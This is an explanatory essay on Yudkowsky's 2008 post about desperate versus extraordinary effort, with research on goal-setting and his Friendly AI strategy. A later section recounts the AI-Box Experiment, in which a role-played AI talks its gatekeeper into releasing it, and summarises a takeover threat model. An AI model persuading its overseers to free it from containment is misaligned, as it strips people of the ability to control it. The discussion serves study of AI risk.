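# "Make an Extraordinary Effort": Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on effort beyond the conventional

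## What the essay says

*Make an Extraordinary Effort*, a short essay Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 7 October 2008, distinguishes working as hard as possible in familiar ways from doing something outside them. Yudkowsky was twenty-nine and had no university degree. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian non-profit he had helped to found in 2000. He worked there on what he called Friendly AI, an artificial intelligence able to improve itself and built so that its goals are good for humanity. He uses the term in the essay without defining it, since regular readers already knew it.

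Those readers came to Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had filled since late 2006 with posts on the systematic errors people make in reasoning. Between 1 and 8 October 2008 Yudkowsky put up five posts there on how to face very hard problems. This essay is the fourth. The first, "Trying to Try", is a warning against aiming merely to have made an attempt, and the fifth is "Shut Up and Do the Impossible!". Yudkowsky later collected the five, with a closing post from 2009, as *Challenging the Difficult* (2017). A wiki page of the same name, LessWrong's *Challenging The Difficult*, has a longer list of fifteen posts, some of them on humility and on lotteries. (LessWrong is the forum to which his posts moved in 2009.)

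### Two epigraphs and a Japanese word

The essay opens with two quotations from the samurai tradition. The first is from the *Budoshoshinshu*, a primer for warriors by Daidoji Yuzan. Yuzan writes that a man who does not intend to surpass others will struggle to reach even the average. The second is from *Flashing Steel* (1995), a manual of Eishin-Ryu swordsmanship by Masayuki Shimabukuro. Shimabukuro writes that a "strong" effort in important matters usually brings only mediocre results, and that anything worthwhile requires the effort of someone under physical attack.

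Yudkowsky says he has repeatedly seen the mediocre results. His own explanation is that very little effort is enough to convince people they have done their best. If so, people's feeling that they tried hard is a poor guide to how hard they tried. He gives no examples, so readers can only compare the claim with their own experience.

The title is easy to misread because the essay uses "extraordinary effort" differently from its epigraph. In the epigraph, Shimabukuro uses the phrase for the exertion of a person whose life is at stake. Yudkowsky calls that a *desperate* effort, and a few paragraphs later he reserves "extraordinary" for something else. This distinction is central to the essay, and it is his own.

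Yudkowsky translates the Japanese *isshokenmei* as "desperate effort". He places it one level above *tsuyoku naritai*, "I want to become stronger", his name for the resolve to keep improving. By his account, *isshokenmei*, which contains characters for "life" and "land", first meant the loyalty that a samurai gave in return for his position and came to mean trying as hard as if one's life were at stake.

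Japanese scholarship supports most of this. In *漢語「一所」の受容と意味変化*, a study of how the word *issho* ("one place") changed meaning, Narumi (鳴海, 2006) explains medieval *isshokenmei* as a term for a warrior who stakes his life on his fief. The word was rare. It appears three times in the texts Narumi searched, all in the *Taiheiki*, a fourteenth-century war chronicle, and each time it describes a piece of land. Speakers later replaced *issho* with *isshō* ("whole life"), producing the usual modern form. Wiktionary's entry for *一生懸命* gives the same derivation, with samurai risking their lives for land they had inherited.

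So the land matters more, and the loyalty less, than Yudkowsky suggests. He also repeats an unnamed source's claim that one spelling means an all-out effort on a single point and the other a lifelong effort. That fits the characters, but historically the two are older and newer forms of one expression. One reader asked whether the word was related to *issho ni*, "together". Both contain the old "one place", but Narumi treats the two changes of meaning as separate and traces "together" to warriors' vows in the war tales to die in the same spot. None of this damages the essay, and the older sense suits it rather well, because a man who stakes his life on one plot of ground is defending what he has and is not looking for another way to live.

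Yudkowsky admires Japan for having a compact phrase for life-or-death effort, *isshokenmei*, and says that a Japanese parent who uses it before an exam is not being glibly hypocritical, as an American parent would be. A more damaging comment under *Make an Extraordinary Effort* came from a reader, apparently living in East Asia, who called the phrase a rote expression that schools drill into children from nursery age. This reader thought it means little more to the average Japanese person than "Try your best." This is one person's impression, but Wiktionary also lists "as hard as one can" and "to the best of one's ability" among the modern meanings. If the commenter was right, *isshokenmei* has the same problem as the "strong" effort in the epigraph, because people who say it feel that they have asked for everything but get only the usual effort.

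### Why rationalists do not do better

People sometimes ask Yudkowsky why self-described rationalists, who study and practise good reasoning, don't seem to do much better in life. He answers, based on his own history, that it takes "a tremendous amount of rationality" before a person stops making stupid mistakes.

Yudkowsky's example is Robert Aumann, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics. Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners with the same prior probabilities cannot disagree once their conclusions are common knowledge between them. He is also a believing Orthodox Jew. Yudkowsky, an atheist, takes this to show that someone can master the mathematics of belief and still not apply it to his own beliefs. He thinks that getting further requires studying the psychology of bias and also *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort to be rational.

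The example persuades only readers who already think that Aumann's faith is a mistake. His theorem does not settle that, since it applies to people with the same priors and does not specify which priors to have. Even if his faith is a mistake, his case shows only that people can fail to apply technical knowledge to their other beliefs. It does not show that a desperate effort would have helped him do so, and Yudkowsky names nobody for whom it did.

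A worse problem with the general claim is that it is very hard to refute. Yudkowsky does not say how much rationality he means by a tremendous amount, so any rationalist who does badly can be said not to have reached it yet, and the failure is no evidence against the method. Testing the claim would require either a person known to be past the threshold or some sign that results improve as people approach it.

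The blogger Scott Alexander looked for such signs six months later. Alexander (2009), in *Extreme Rationality*, was replying to later posts on the same theme, not to this essay, but his argument bears directly on it. He granted that ordinary good sense brings large benefits, but he doubted the added benefit of "x-rationality", his name for the special techniques taught on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, to someone already intelligent and scientifically literate. He counted only practical gains such as money, status, popularity and scientific discovery, and left out clarity of mind, which he said he had gained in plenty.

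Alexander found very little evidence that x-rationality had practical benefits. When another member of the forum asked readers what it had done for them, only a handful replied, and most of their answers were not very practical. Alexander also looked at history. The followers of Alfred Korzybski, who taught a discipline of clear thinking called General Semantics, produced no unusual number of geniuses, and Isaac Newton did his work without any formal theory of rationality. Alexander estimated the correlation between x-rationality and success at about 0.1, perhaps 0.2 in fields like finance.

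He offered several reasons why the figure might be so low:

- Willpower runs out first. Extra skill at deciding is of little use to people who do not carry out their decisions, just as adding more of one chemical does nothing when another has run short.
- Most people already reason quite well about their own business, whatever they say about politics or religion.
- Much skill is not explicit at all. A good pool player does not get better by studying calculus.
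- Looks, height, social ability and much else also affect success, and can drown out a small advantage in reasoning.

Alexander's evidence is thin too. The 0.1 is a guess, and a thread of self-reports reveals little about people who did not answer. He knew this and proposed that readers tally every decision that took a few seconds of conscious thought and mark those where x-rationality had a serious chance, say 33%, of changing the outcome. He tried this for a few days and found practically none. He fairly called the experiment terribly controlled, but it could have produced evidence against his view, whereas Yudkowsky names no possible evidence against his claim about a tremendous amount of rationality.

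Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had worked out his techniques while trying to solve his own problem in AI, and that anyone who attacked a similar problem would find many more of them useful, even necessary. He said that he could not have done the job as he was in 2000. He described what readers were seeing as a by-product of that work, which he had never designed as a complete art for improving everyday life. He also cited evidence-based medicine as something that people with unusual skill in rationality had created.

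Alexander partly conceded the medical example and admitted that he had set the bar for an x-rationalist too high. He now guessed that training in statistics and bias could raise performance in some fields by 10 to 20 percent for those who really understood it. But he expected the first year of training to help most and each later year to help less. That is close to the opposite of what Yudkowsky had said in October, that the rewards come after long effort. Neither man had data on how the benefit grows with training. In his reply, Yudkowsky defends his methods for a small class of very hard problems, but not the remark about doing better in life, which he had set out to address.

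Near the end of his post, Alexander observes that no swimmer, however good, can swim across the Pacific. Crossing it takes a different sort of thinking, and he says that likewise nobody will reach a much more powerful art of rationality by trying very hard to overcome biases. Yudkowsky had already made nearly the same point using the example of lifting a truck.

### Japan, America and the truck

Yudkowsky comes to the truck through a puzzle about Japan. He asks why Japan does not lead the United States in science if desperate effort matters so much and Japan has both the phrase and the more studious students. He answers by contrasting the Western proverb that the squeaky wheel gets the grease with the Japanese one that the nail that sticks up gets hammered down. He argues that Americans are more willing to take risks, start companies and break with the crowd, and that since they are ahead,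 this willingness must matter at least as much as desperate effort. He admits that the observation is hardly original.

The essay's comparison of the United States and Japan is anecdotal. The two countries differ in size, wealth, language, immigration and recent history, any of which might explain a lead in science. One commenter disputed that the United States was ahead, citing a news report from that August that it had passed Japan in patent applications for the first time since 1963. Because the United States had more than twice as many people, the commenter thought Japan was well ahead per person. Others replied that patents are a poor measure of innovation, because university researchers and open-source programmers often do not file for them, a company can split one idea into ten applications, and the two patent offices may not require the same degree of novelty.

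Somebody then noted that the chemistry Nobel of 8 October had gone to two Americans and a Japanese scientist based in the United States. The physics prize, announced the day before, had gone to three men born in Japan, two of whom worked there. A single week's news can support either side, and the comparison is best read as an illustration.

Yudkowsky writes that anyone who can summon willpower for thirty seconds can lift more than usual. Willpower is not enough to lift a truck, however, and success then depends on doing something out of the ordinary. That may be something school did not teach and other people neither expect nor understand. It may mean leaving a comfortable routine and taking on difficulties for which one has no ready mental program. Yudkowsky says that *isshokenmei*, or desperate effort, does not include any of this. He ranks extraordinary effort above desperate effort and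 also calls it more dangerous. Most of the remaining text is about that danger and about people who had told him that work on Friendly AI was futile.

With the post that followed a day later, this gives four levels:

- **Becoming stronger** (*tsuyoku naritai*): the resolve to keep improving on one's past performance.
- **Desperate effort** (*isshokenmei*): all-out exertion, as if one's life were at stake, along lines one already knows.
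- **Extraordinary effort**: trying in ways one was not trained in and others do not expect, at the risk that this brings.
- **Doing the impossible**: taking on, and meaning to solve, a problem that one can see no way to solve.

The second level in the list, desperate effort, concerns how hard a person works, while the third, extraordinary effort, concerns what the person does, so the list is not a single scale of intensity. Someone can work to exhaustion without having an unusual idea, or have one without working hard. One of the first commenters argued that results depend only on getting cause and effect right, not on how hard anyone works.

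The truck example also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Yudkowsky draws. It shows that some tasks cannot be done by a given method, however hard someone tries. But people routinely lift trucks with jacks and cranes. The person straining at the bumper needs a better method, and often somebody else already has one. Learning it may take only a phone call, and it need not involve surprising anyone or bypassing what Yudkowsky calls "the System". His four levels have no separate place for this step, although it is usually easier and safer than inventing something new. There is a case for an extraordinary effort only when no such method exists, or when the people who have one cannot or will not use it.

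## Checking whether you are aiming at the result

People look for a better method only once they notice that their current one is failing. Someone who only wants to have tried may never notice, because they did try. Yudkowsky had discussed this problem in *Trying to Try*, published six days before the essay on extraordinary effort. It starts with a line from the *Star Wars* films, in which Yoda tells his pupil Luke Skywalker to do or not do, because "there is no try". Yudkowsky had long thought this stupid, since nobody can win just by choosing to and no plan is certain to work.

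### The switch and the plan

His example is a light switch. A person who says "I'm going to flip that switch" already means to try, in the ordinary sense of choosing the plan most likely to work and carrying it out. The plan may fail, but the person wants a flipped switch, not, as Yudkowsky puts it, a 97.2% probability of one.

Suppose the person instead says, "I'm going to *try* to flip that switch." In everyday speech, this only adds that the plan may fail. Yudkowsky takes it more literally. If "I'm going to flip that switch" already means trying, adding "try" means trying to try, and the goal changes from flipping the switch to having a plan that might flip it. Almost any plan meets that goal before the person has touched the switch.

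In principle, changing the goal from flipping the switch to maximising the chance of flipping it should be harmless, because the best plan is the same for both. Yudkowsky grants that an AI able to modify itself should reach the same result with either goal. But he thinks humans stop requiring the best plan, because it is much easier to convince themselves that they have maximised their chances than that they will succeed. They can settle for the first plan they think of and justify it as optimal by inventing a worse one for comparison.

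Yudkowsky says that doing your best with "available resources" means, in practice, doing whatever you can without inconvenience, using the money in your pocket minus the price of your usual lunch. He borrows a remedy from the fantasy novelist Steven Brust, which is to ask what needs to be done instead of what you can do.

One commenter under *Trying to Try* uses "I'll try" differently, to announce extra effort because the task might fail, and would call Yudkowsky's version "pretending to try". The commenter's self-deception is instead to think that the problem is too hard to be worth starting, which a check for half-hearted attempts would miss.

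### An example with $10,000

Yudkowsky writes that what needs doing may cost three times your life savings. Suppose a woman has $10,000 saved and must pay $30,000 for an operation by 1 June, three months away.

If she asks what her best is, she begins with what she can spare. She keeps most of her savings for emergencies and the rest for rent, which leaves her one dollar after lunch. A lottery ticket costs a dollar and has, say, one chance in a million of paying $30,000, while keeping the dollar has no chance of closing the gap. The ticket is therefore the best use of her available resources, and it uses 100% of them. By this standard, buying it counts as success, even though the ticket is worth three cents on average and she is $20,000 short.

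If she starts from the $30,000 she needs, she has to look for more money. She can sell her car for $6,000 and earn $5,000 from extra shifts, which brings her to $21,000. If her aim were to do her best, she could stop there with a clear conscience. But she is still $9,000 short, so she has to ask for a loan or ask the hospital to take the rest in instalments. Her mistake was to leave her car, the extra shifts and the people she could ask out of her count of resources, not to maximise her chances.

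The same example shows what is wrong with Yudkowsky's closing advice to "win, or fail". If everyone refuses to lend, she could put all $10,000 on twelve numbers at a roulette table. On a wheel with a single zero, this pays $30,000 with probability 12/37, or about 32%, and otherwise leaves her with nothing. A person who cares only about reaching $30,000 should prefer the wheel to any plan with a smaller chance. That may be right if the operation would save her life, but it would be absurd if she wanted the money for a new car. The goal therefore has to include a limit on what one is willing to give up for it. A commenter under *Trying to Try* warned that anyone who stops asking "what can I do?" ends up gambling in one way or another.

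Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, made the related point that it is often correct to make only a limited effort. When he was younger he tried to become a historian and failed, then tried to become a mathematician and succeeded. He could have given up sleep to become a historian, but he thought that would have been dumb. He wrote that "superficial trying" is the right approach when things are hard and not that important. This seems right, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, because Armstrong knew how much effort he was making and did not tell himself that it was everything he had. He also proposed a better answer for Luke, whose spaceship has sunk in a swamp. Luke would say that he will try to lift it with the Force, then with a lever, then with a crane, and if all that fails he will look for another way off the planet. This Luke uses the word "try" throughout and is plainly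 aiming at the result. Someone replied that he would then have rescued his ship without learning to use the Force, which was the purpose of Yoda's lesson.

A third commenter, writing as a mechanical engineer, tries things "in order to gain information". For example, a second rocket may blow up like the first, but this time the instruments will be recording. He runs a plan he expects to fail to learn which of several problems will stop it. He thought that Yudkowsky, by not yet writing any AI code, was missing the chance to find out early how hard the problem is. Another reader called such advice highly irresponsible for an AI that might improve itself. An attempt made to gain information still aims at a result, and one can check whether it produced that information. It is a good method as long as people can survive the failure.

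### What experiments on goals have found

Psychologists have tested something close to Yudkowsky's claim for decades. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory, built on experiments about performance at work, holds that people do better with a specific, difficult goal than with a vague one. In the typical experiment, researchers give one group a definite target and tell the other to "do your best".

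*Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change* (Epton, Currie and Armitage, 2017) pooled 384 such tests from 141 papers, with 16,523 participants. It included only randomised trials in which the goal was the sole difference between the two groups. About two thirds of the comparison groups had a "do your best" goal, and most of the others had no goal. The average effect was d = 0.34, which means that the average person in the goal-setting groups did better than about 63% of the comparison group. Earlier meta-analyses had found larger effects, from 0.42 to 0.56, but most of them had included weaker, correlational studies.

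Hard goals had an effect of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for easy and moderate goals. A goal counted as hard if it was at least one standard deviation above normal performance or if fewer than 15% of people reached it.

So there is decent evidence that "do your best" gets less out of people than a definite, demanding target does. The woman who needs "$30,000 by 1 June" has such a target, and the woman who will "do what she can" does not. But the experiments are a long way from the problems Yudkowsky had in mind:

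- Two thirds of the tests used university students, and about half set cognitive tasks such as completing a maze in a certain number of moves. The average follow-up was two weeks.
- Only ten of the goals were improbable, too few to analyse. Epton and colleagues warn that goals beyond a person's reach may lower achievement.
- Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, although the larger studies taken alone still gave 0.38.
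- Somebody else set the goal in about three quarters of the tests. The analysis found no difference when participants set their own, but even then they did so because an experimenter had asked them to.

The last limit matters most because *Trying to Try* concerns a resolution that people make privately. The nearest evidence on resolve is discouraging. In studies that combined a goal with a deliberate act of commitment, the effect was only 0.20, significantly lower than for goals alone. Goals also worked less well in studies that asked participants how committed they felt, perhaps because some participants realised they were not committed.

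*Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses*, a review from December 2025, lists one meta-analysis in which goals had an average effect of 0.47 on performance. Process goals, which concern how to carry out the movements, had an effect of 1.36, compared with 0.44 for performance goals, such as a personal best time, and 0.09 for outcome goals, such as winning the match. If this holds more widely, winning is a poor goal to have in mind while playing, though it can still be the right standard afterwards, when the player decides whether the training is working.

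*Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement published in Australia in January 2026, recommends goals that are difficult yet attainable. It cites a study in which people with hard walking goals walked further than people with easy ones, even when they missed the target. It adds that hard goals can bring stress and a sense of failure, and that some people drop out.

### Intending to solve it

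A week after *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky noticed that his own advice had the same flaw. "Make an extraordinary effort" also makes effort the goal, so a person can succeed at it and still fail at the task. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he imagines someone who follows the advice by leaving his comfort zone, brainstorming for five minutes and producing all sorts of wacky ideas, then finds that none is good enough and goes home.

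The task here is the AI-Box Experiment, a game that Yudkowsky had played against people who thought a powerful AI could be safely locked in a computer. He played the AI, and his opponent played the gatekeeper, who would get money for refusing to let it out. Many onlookers thought the AI could not win, because the gatekeeper can keep saying no. Yudkowsky won the first two games, for $10 and $20. He later played three more with thousands of dollars at stake, winning one and losing two.

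Yudkowsky asks people to really intend to solve the problem, rather than to make an effort, while keeping clearly in view every reason it looks insoluble. Those who lose sight of the reasons will seize on a false solution, like the onlookers who guessed that he had offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars, which the gatekeeper would just refuse. He also forbids easing the strain by talking yourself into confidence. He says not to add "one iota" to your true estimate of success, because people who expect to win may not work very hard.

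Most of this is coherent, because someone can aim at a result without expecting to achieve it. A surgeon who gives a patient one chance in ten can still choose every step of the operation by asking whether it will save the patient, and keep going after colleagues would agree that she had done what she could. She uses the forecast to decide whether to operate and what to risk on it, and her intention to save the patient to decide when she is finished.

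A very low estimate conflicts with Yudkowsky's claim that anyone who believes they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard, because a person who honestly puts their chance of success at 1% does believe they will fail. He gets around this by suggesting that one might be justified in refusing to use probabilities here, and says he cannot put a number on his own chance of building a Friendly AI. Any such number would be unstable, but someone deciding whether to give ten years or all their savings to a problem needs at least a rough estimate, and intending to succeed doesn't provide one. It seems better to make the estimate when deciding how much to commit, ignore it while searching for a solution, and revisit it on a date set in advance.

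It is unclear whether people can do this. *On Really Trying* reports that its author is far more motivated and effective at logic puzzles when assured that a correct answer exists. In a comment on *Trying to Try*, a reader named Nick said that "I will do X" feels dishonest when success is unlikely. Someone replied that the body adapts to what the mind says, and advised running ten miles while telling yourself that you are a great runner. Yudkowsky ruled out this kind of self-persuasion a week later, though it may work for some people.

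There is a little evidence on keeping a goal and its obstacles in mind together. In a technique called mental contrasting, people picture the result they want and then what stands in the way. In one version, they also make plans such as "if this obstacle comes up, I will do that". *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 21 studies of this version with 15,907 participants and found a small to moderate benefit (an effect size of 0.336), probably inflated by publication bias. So thinking about obstacles need not reduce effort. However, the benefit may come largely from the if-then plans, and a person facing an "impossible" problem by definition has few such plans.

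### Exercises

The best-known check is a five-minute timer. It goes back to *Use the Try Harder, Luke*, the second post of that October, in which Yudkowsky invents an argument between the *Star Wars* director George Lucas and Mark Hamill, who played Luke. Hamill cannot believe that Luke lifts the ship halfway out of the swamp, drops it and declares the task impossible. He begs Lucas to let Luke try for five more minutes. Lucas replies that people wouldn't try for five minutes even "if the fate of humanity were at stake". One commenter defended Luke, arguing that a novice who has strained at a heavy weight and barely moved it has reason to doubt a champion weightlifter who calls it an easy lift, and may hurt his back if he continues.

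In 2018 the blogger alkjash turned the idea into a drill called Yoda Timers in *Hammertime Day 2*, part of a thirty-day course. You pick a "bug", something in your life that you would like to fix, set a timer for five minutes, and fix it. The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, taught the same exercise as "Resolve Cycles".

Readers reported their results in the comments. One had put off every recipe with white vinegar for years because the lid was annoying, then took twenty seconds to realize that other brands have different lids. Another found a nail file by texting the family, but made no progress on a habit of scrolling through films without watching any. The workshop staff liked to tell of an unemployed participant who phoned a friend and had a job within five minutes. These stories come from people who chose to post them, and most of the bugs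 were small, but they suggest that some problems last for years only because nobody has spent five minutes on them.

The timer helps less with hard problems. Three weeks later, in *Day 12*, alkjash wrote that the drill trains desperate effort, which means doing the known thing as well and as fast as possible, and doubted ever having made an extraordinary effort. Another limit is that five minutes is an easy standard to meet. Yudkowsky had already written in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that AI researchers who dutifully gave Friendly AI five minutes by the clock would come up with nothing, because they would only be intending to have tried.

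Another exercise is to stop using the word "try" for a few weeks, at least about yourself. Instead of saying "I'm trying to write the introduction", you have to describe what you are doing, which may be sitting in front of a screen until enough time has passed to stop without embarrassment. Unlike the timer exercise, this shows you directly when an attempt is empty. "Try" is a useful word, so people can go back to it afterwards.

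In *How to Actually Succeed*, Jordan Arel (2022) asks readers to identify the single most important next action. Arel wanted to found a new kind of market, but noticed that he was drawn to the bottom of his to-do list and away from the first item, which was difficult and likely to fail. He calls the respectable tasks that take its place "noble obstacles". The woman who needs $30,000 might spend a week comparing savings accounts when she should first ask whether anyone will lend her $9,000, because her plan depends on the answer. Arel also wants a plan whose assumptions have passed a test and which is "eminently likely" to work if carried out properly. That is sensible for most projects, but it would rule out the long shots that Yudkowsky is writing about.

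None of these exercises has a measure of progress. Daniel Burfoot, a commenter under *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, pointed out that someone training for a marathon can get up at six every morning and run ten miles, but he knew of nothing similar for rationality. In chess or tennis, he argued, an average person with thousands of hours of practice will beat a gifted beginner. He thought the lack of such practice in rationality was probably why raw intelligence seems to determine who is good at it.

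Yudkowsky replied that he had complained of the same lack in his first post on the blog. He called Burfoot's explanation "very, very deep" but said he was not sure how true it was. Another reader thought it was a tautology, because "intelligence" is just our word for whatever makes people do well at such things. Burfoot's practical point still holds if the explanation is a tautology. A runner can compare this month's time with last month's, but someone who has done a hundred five-minute timers can only count how many of the bugs they chose to work on are gone.

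## Deciding when ordinary methods are not enough: the case of Friendly AI

Someone who is really aiming at a result still has to decide whether ordinary methods can reach it. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, Yudkowsky introduces a rule for this with a story about a friend of his little brother, who wanted to change the rules of a complex, well-designed game because playing anything by the ordinary rules bored him. Yudkowsky told him to break rules only when he had "an overwhelmingly good reason", and said that this would bring him enough trouble for a lifetime.

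Later in the essay, Yudkowsky grants that keeping things as ordinary as possible can be a useful heuristic, because the risks of unusual steps add up. He also wants people to consider what they lose by staying ordinary, which is sometimes more than they can accept. That loss is easy to overlook, since others rarely blame a person for failing in the usual way.

### The torn muscle and the truck

Yudkowsky calls extraordinary effort more dangerous than desperate effort. Someone who strains at a heavy weight may tear a muscle and even do permanent damage. If a creative idea for lifting a truck goes wrong, it could blow up the truck and any bystanders. He also compares a businessperson who works desperately to avoid bankruptcy with one who goes to extraordinary lengths for profit in order to hide an embezzlement.

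The person with the truck means well and makes a mistake, while the embezzler uses ingenuity to pursue a bad aim, but both harm other people. People also know how a familiar method tends to fail and have usually made rules to limit the damage, which they cannot have done for a method someone has just invented. The contrast with desperate effort is not strict, though, because a driver who desperately pushes on through the night can also kill a stranger.

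An invented numerical example shows how the rule might work. Suppose success is worth 100. The ordinary route succeeds 2% of the time and harms nobody, so it is worth 2 on average. An unusual route succeeds 10% of the time but has a 5% chance of doing harm H to others, so it is worth 10 − 0.05H on average. That is more than the ordinary route is worth only if H is below 160.

So the sum can favour risking a harm larger than the whole prize. That may be acceptable if the people at risk also stand to gain, but much less so if one person collects the 100 and strangers suffer the H. The limit is also very sensitive to the estimates:

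| Change to the example | The unusual route qualifies if H is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 160 |
| It succeeds 5% of the time, not 10% | 60 |
| It does harm 10% of the time, not 5% | 80 |
| Both of these | 30 |
| It must be at least three times as good as the ordinary route | 80 |

The person making the estimates is usually the one who had the idea and is likely to err in its favour, so it makes sense to require an "overwhelmingly" good reason rather than just a positive balance. The last row shows one way to do this, although Yudkowsky gives no figure.

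### Experiments on stretch goals

The nearest experimental evidence concerns stretch goals, targets that an organisation cannot reach just by working a little harder. Advocates say these force people to look for new strategies. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this claim with a computer simulation of a start-up airline. Players ran the airline for ten simulated years, deciding every quarter on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing and the range of services.

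The experimenters randomly assigned each player or team a moderate or a stretch profit goal. They based the moderate goal on the median result in pilot runs and the stretch goal on the 90th percentile. In the first experiment, the goals were $60 million and $315 million. The players were 134 managers on an executive MBA course, who worked in 50 teams, and the analysis included 39 of those teams. In the second experiment, 59 students played alone and earned bonuses for reaching their targets. Everyone played two practice rounds before a third that counted.

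Stretch goals increased the spread of results. Among the managers, the standard deviation of profit was $219 million with a stretch goal and $113 million with a moderate one. Among the students, it was $527 million and $115 million. The median team of managers made $6 million with a stretch goal and more than $110 million with a moderate one, but neither the mean nor the median differed significantly in either experiment. Only 19% of the manager teams and 13% of the students with a stretch goal reached it or came close.

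"No significant difference" is weak evidence here because the samples were small and the results varied widely. Students with stretch goals made an average profit of $362 million, compared with $149 million for the others, a gap that would matter a great deal if it were real. But the stretch-goal students' average profit relative to its spread was about half as high (0.67 against 1.31), and that difference was statistically significant.

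Gary and colleagues also looked at how the spread arose. Students with stretch goals made more drastic changes, altering decisions by over 30% from one quarter to the next. A few found a strategy that worked, but many others fell far behind and set themselves a lower goal or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. The stretch-goal group's commitment to the assigned goal fell from 5.4 at the start to 4.0 before the last round, while the moderate group's rose slightly.

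Whether a wide spread of outcomes is good depends on who bears it. Gary and colleagues note that a venture capital fund can pay for its many failures with a few enormous successes, whereas a family with most of its wealth in one firm cannot. Similarly, a society may gain if a thousand people each attempt something unlikely, even if most of them would have done better elsewhere, but each of them has only one career. The gamble looks better when the typical result is worth nothing, as Yudkowsky thought it was in AI. The experiments cannot help with H, because the only firms that failed in them were simulated airlines.

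### What people told Yudkowsky, and what he answered

Yudkowsky says he has lost count of the people who told him that work on Friendly AI was futile. Some said that powerful corporations would build the first AIs and care only about profit. Others said that the military would build them as weapons. He wonders whether they ever considered trying for something other than the default outcome. He disagrees with their assumptions, but says that if he shared them he would not shrug and go on his way.

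He expected a very bad outcome by default. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an outside assessment of his institute, summarises the reasoning: a sufficiently powerful AI will reshape the world to suit its goals, and people will be unable to stop it. Unless its makers take great care, those goals will be disastrous for humanity, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible.

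His reply works against someone who uses the objection as a reason to do nothing. If corporations are about to build something terrible, that is a reason to act, provided that something can be done. But the objection can also be about how to act. Someone who expects a corporation to build the first AI might join it, develop methods it could use, or ask a government to regulate it. Yudkowsky's reply does not show that a small independent institute is better than any of these options.

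People told Yudkowsky to get a doctorate and publish many papers on ordinary subjects, because otherwise scientists and investors would not listen to him. He answers that this would be a detour of at least ten years, even if he could skip the bachelor's degree by passing tests. He asks whether they really think humanity can survive "if every single person does everything the ordinary, normal, default way". Perhaps it can't, but it does not follow that he in particular should skip the doctorate. The conclusion that somebody must leave the default path applies equally to every reader, and it would be a disaster if they all acted on it.

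The numbers in the invented example change if ten people independently face the same choice and one success is enough for all of them. If they all take the unusual route, the chance of at least one success is 65%, compared with 18% if they all take the ordinary one. But each accident does separate harm, and ten unusual attempts cause an average of half an accident, so the unusual route is better for the group only if H is below about 94. If nine have already taken the unusual route, the limit for the tenth is about 62, because there is already a 61% chance that one of the others will succeed. Hardly anyone was working on Friendly AI in 2008, so this consideration favoured Yudkowsky then, but it favours each newcomer less.

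### The basement plan

Yudkowsky did not want a plan that needed a majority of people, or even 10% of them, to think outside their comfort zone, so he favoured what he calls the "brain in a box in a basement", a small, privately funded project that would build the AI itself. It needed only a few donors and researchers willing to do something slightly extraordinary. But it demands far more of those few, who have to solve a problem nobody knows how to solve before much richer competitors build an AI without solving it, while avoiding any mistake that could itself be catastrophic.

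He had explained a day earlier, in *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), why he was willing to attempt such problems. People use "impossible" both for things that someone has proved cannot happen and for things they cannot see how to do. A problem of the second kind may look much easier after a year or two of work, if the person has the ability and avoids dead ends, but those who give up at once never find out. His example is the founding of his institute. In 1998 he told Brian Atkins, later its first funder, that building a self-improving AI would take a Manhattan Project and thirty years. A year or two later he thought that a small organisation could begin with open-source software, and the two of them went ahead, though Yudkowsky adds that this strategy was "entirely wrong".

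The example shows that a problem can come to look easier without being any closer to a solution. Yudkowsky had not solved Friendly AI in 2008 and could not yet know whether he had made progress or the problem only looked easier to him. He acknowledges that the attempt puts years of one's life at stake and that most people should stick to the possible. He also writes that "Learning when to lose hope is an important skill in life," but does not say how to learn it.

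Phil Goetz, commenting on the same post, argued that science began when some philosophers gave up "impossible" problems for ones they had a chance of solving, and that this eventually solved most of the impossible ones too. This approach is a serious alternative, but it took thousands of years, and Yudkowsky believed he was working to a deadline.

By 2013 Yudkowsky was less committed to building the AI at his own institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That October he discussed its plans with several sceptics. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he describes the mission as "just go do it", since civilisation was not dealing with the problem. He adds that the AI need not be built at MIRI, but that its makers would have to design it for safety from the start. He never had much hope of handing safety results to some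 other project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world.

Two of the sceptics questioned this. Jacob Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in the design they could add it. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that an AI was necessarily dangerous because it contained parts whose workings nobody could inspect. He guessed that Google might build a visual system comparable to the human one within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky was happy to include such a part in a Friendly AI, but was much more pessimistic about adding friendliness to a finished AI. The disagreement mattered for the choice of route, because an institute outside the industry can contribute much more if companies can use its results late in the process.

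### How the forecasts turned out

The people who expected corporations to get there first were right about who would build the leading systems. The newest models that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *AI #195*, in November 2026, came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It is harder to say whether such companies care only about profit. The forecast also doesn't prove that the work was futile, since someone can correctly predict who will build the systems and still be wrong to say that nothing can affect how they do it.

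The ten-year detour would have ended in 2018. If Yudkowsky had expected to have thirty years to work before powerful AI arrived, a doctorate would have had to make the last twenty 1.5 times as productive to make up for the first ten. Counting only the eighteen years he actually had up to 2026, the remaining eight would have had to be 2.25 times as productive. Either seems possible if scientists really would have listened to him more. Doctoral students also do research, so the ten years need not have been lost. But he would have written less in the years when almost nobody else was making the case. Nobody can settle this in hindsight, but it was less obvious than he made it sound that he couldn't spare the time.

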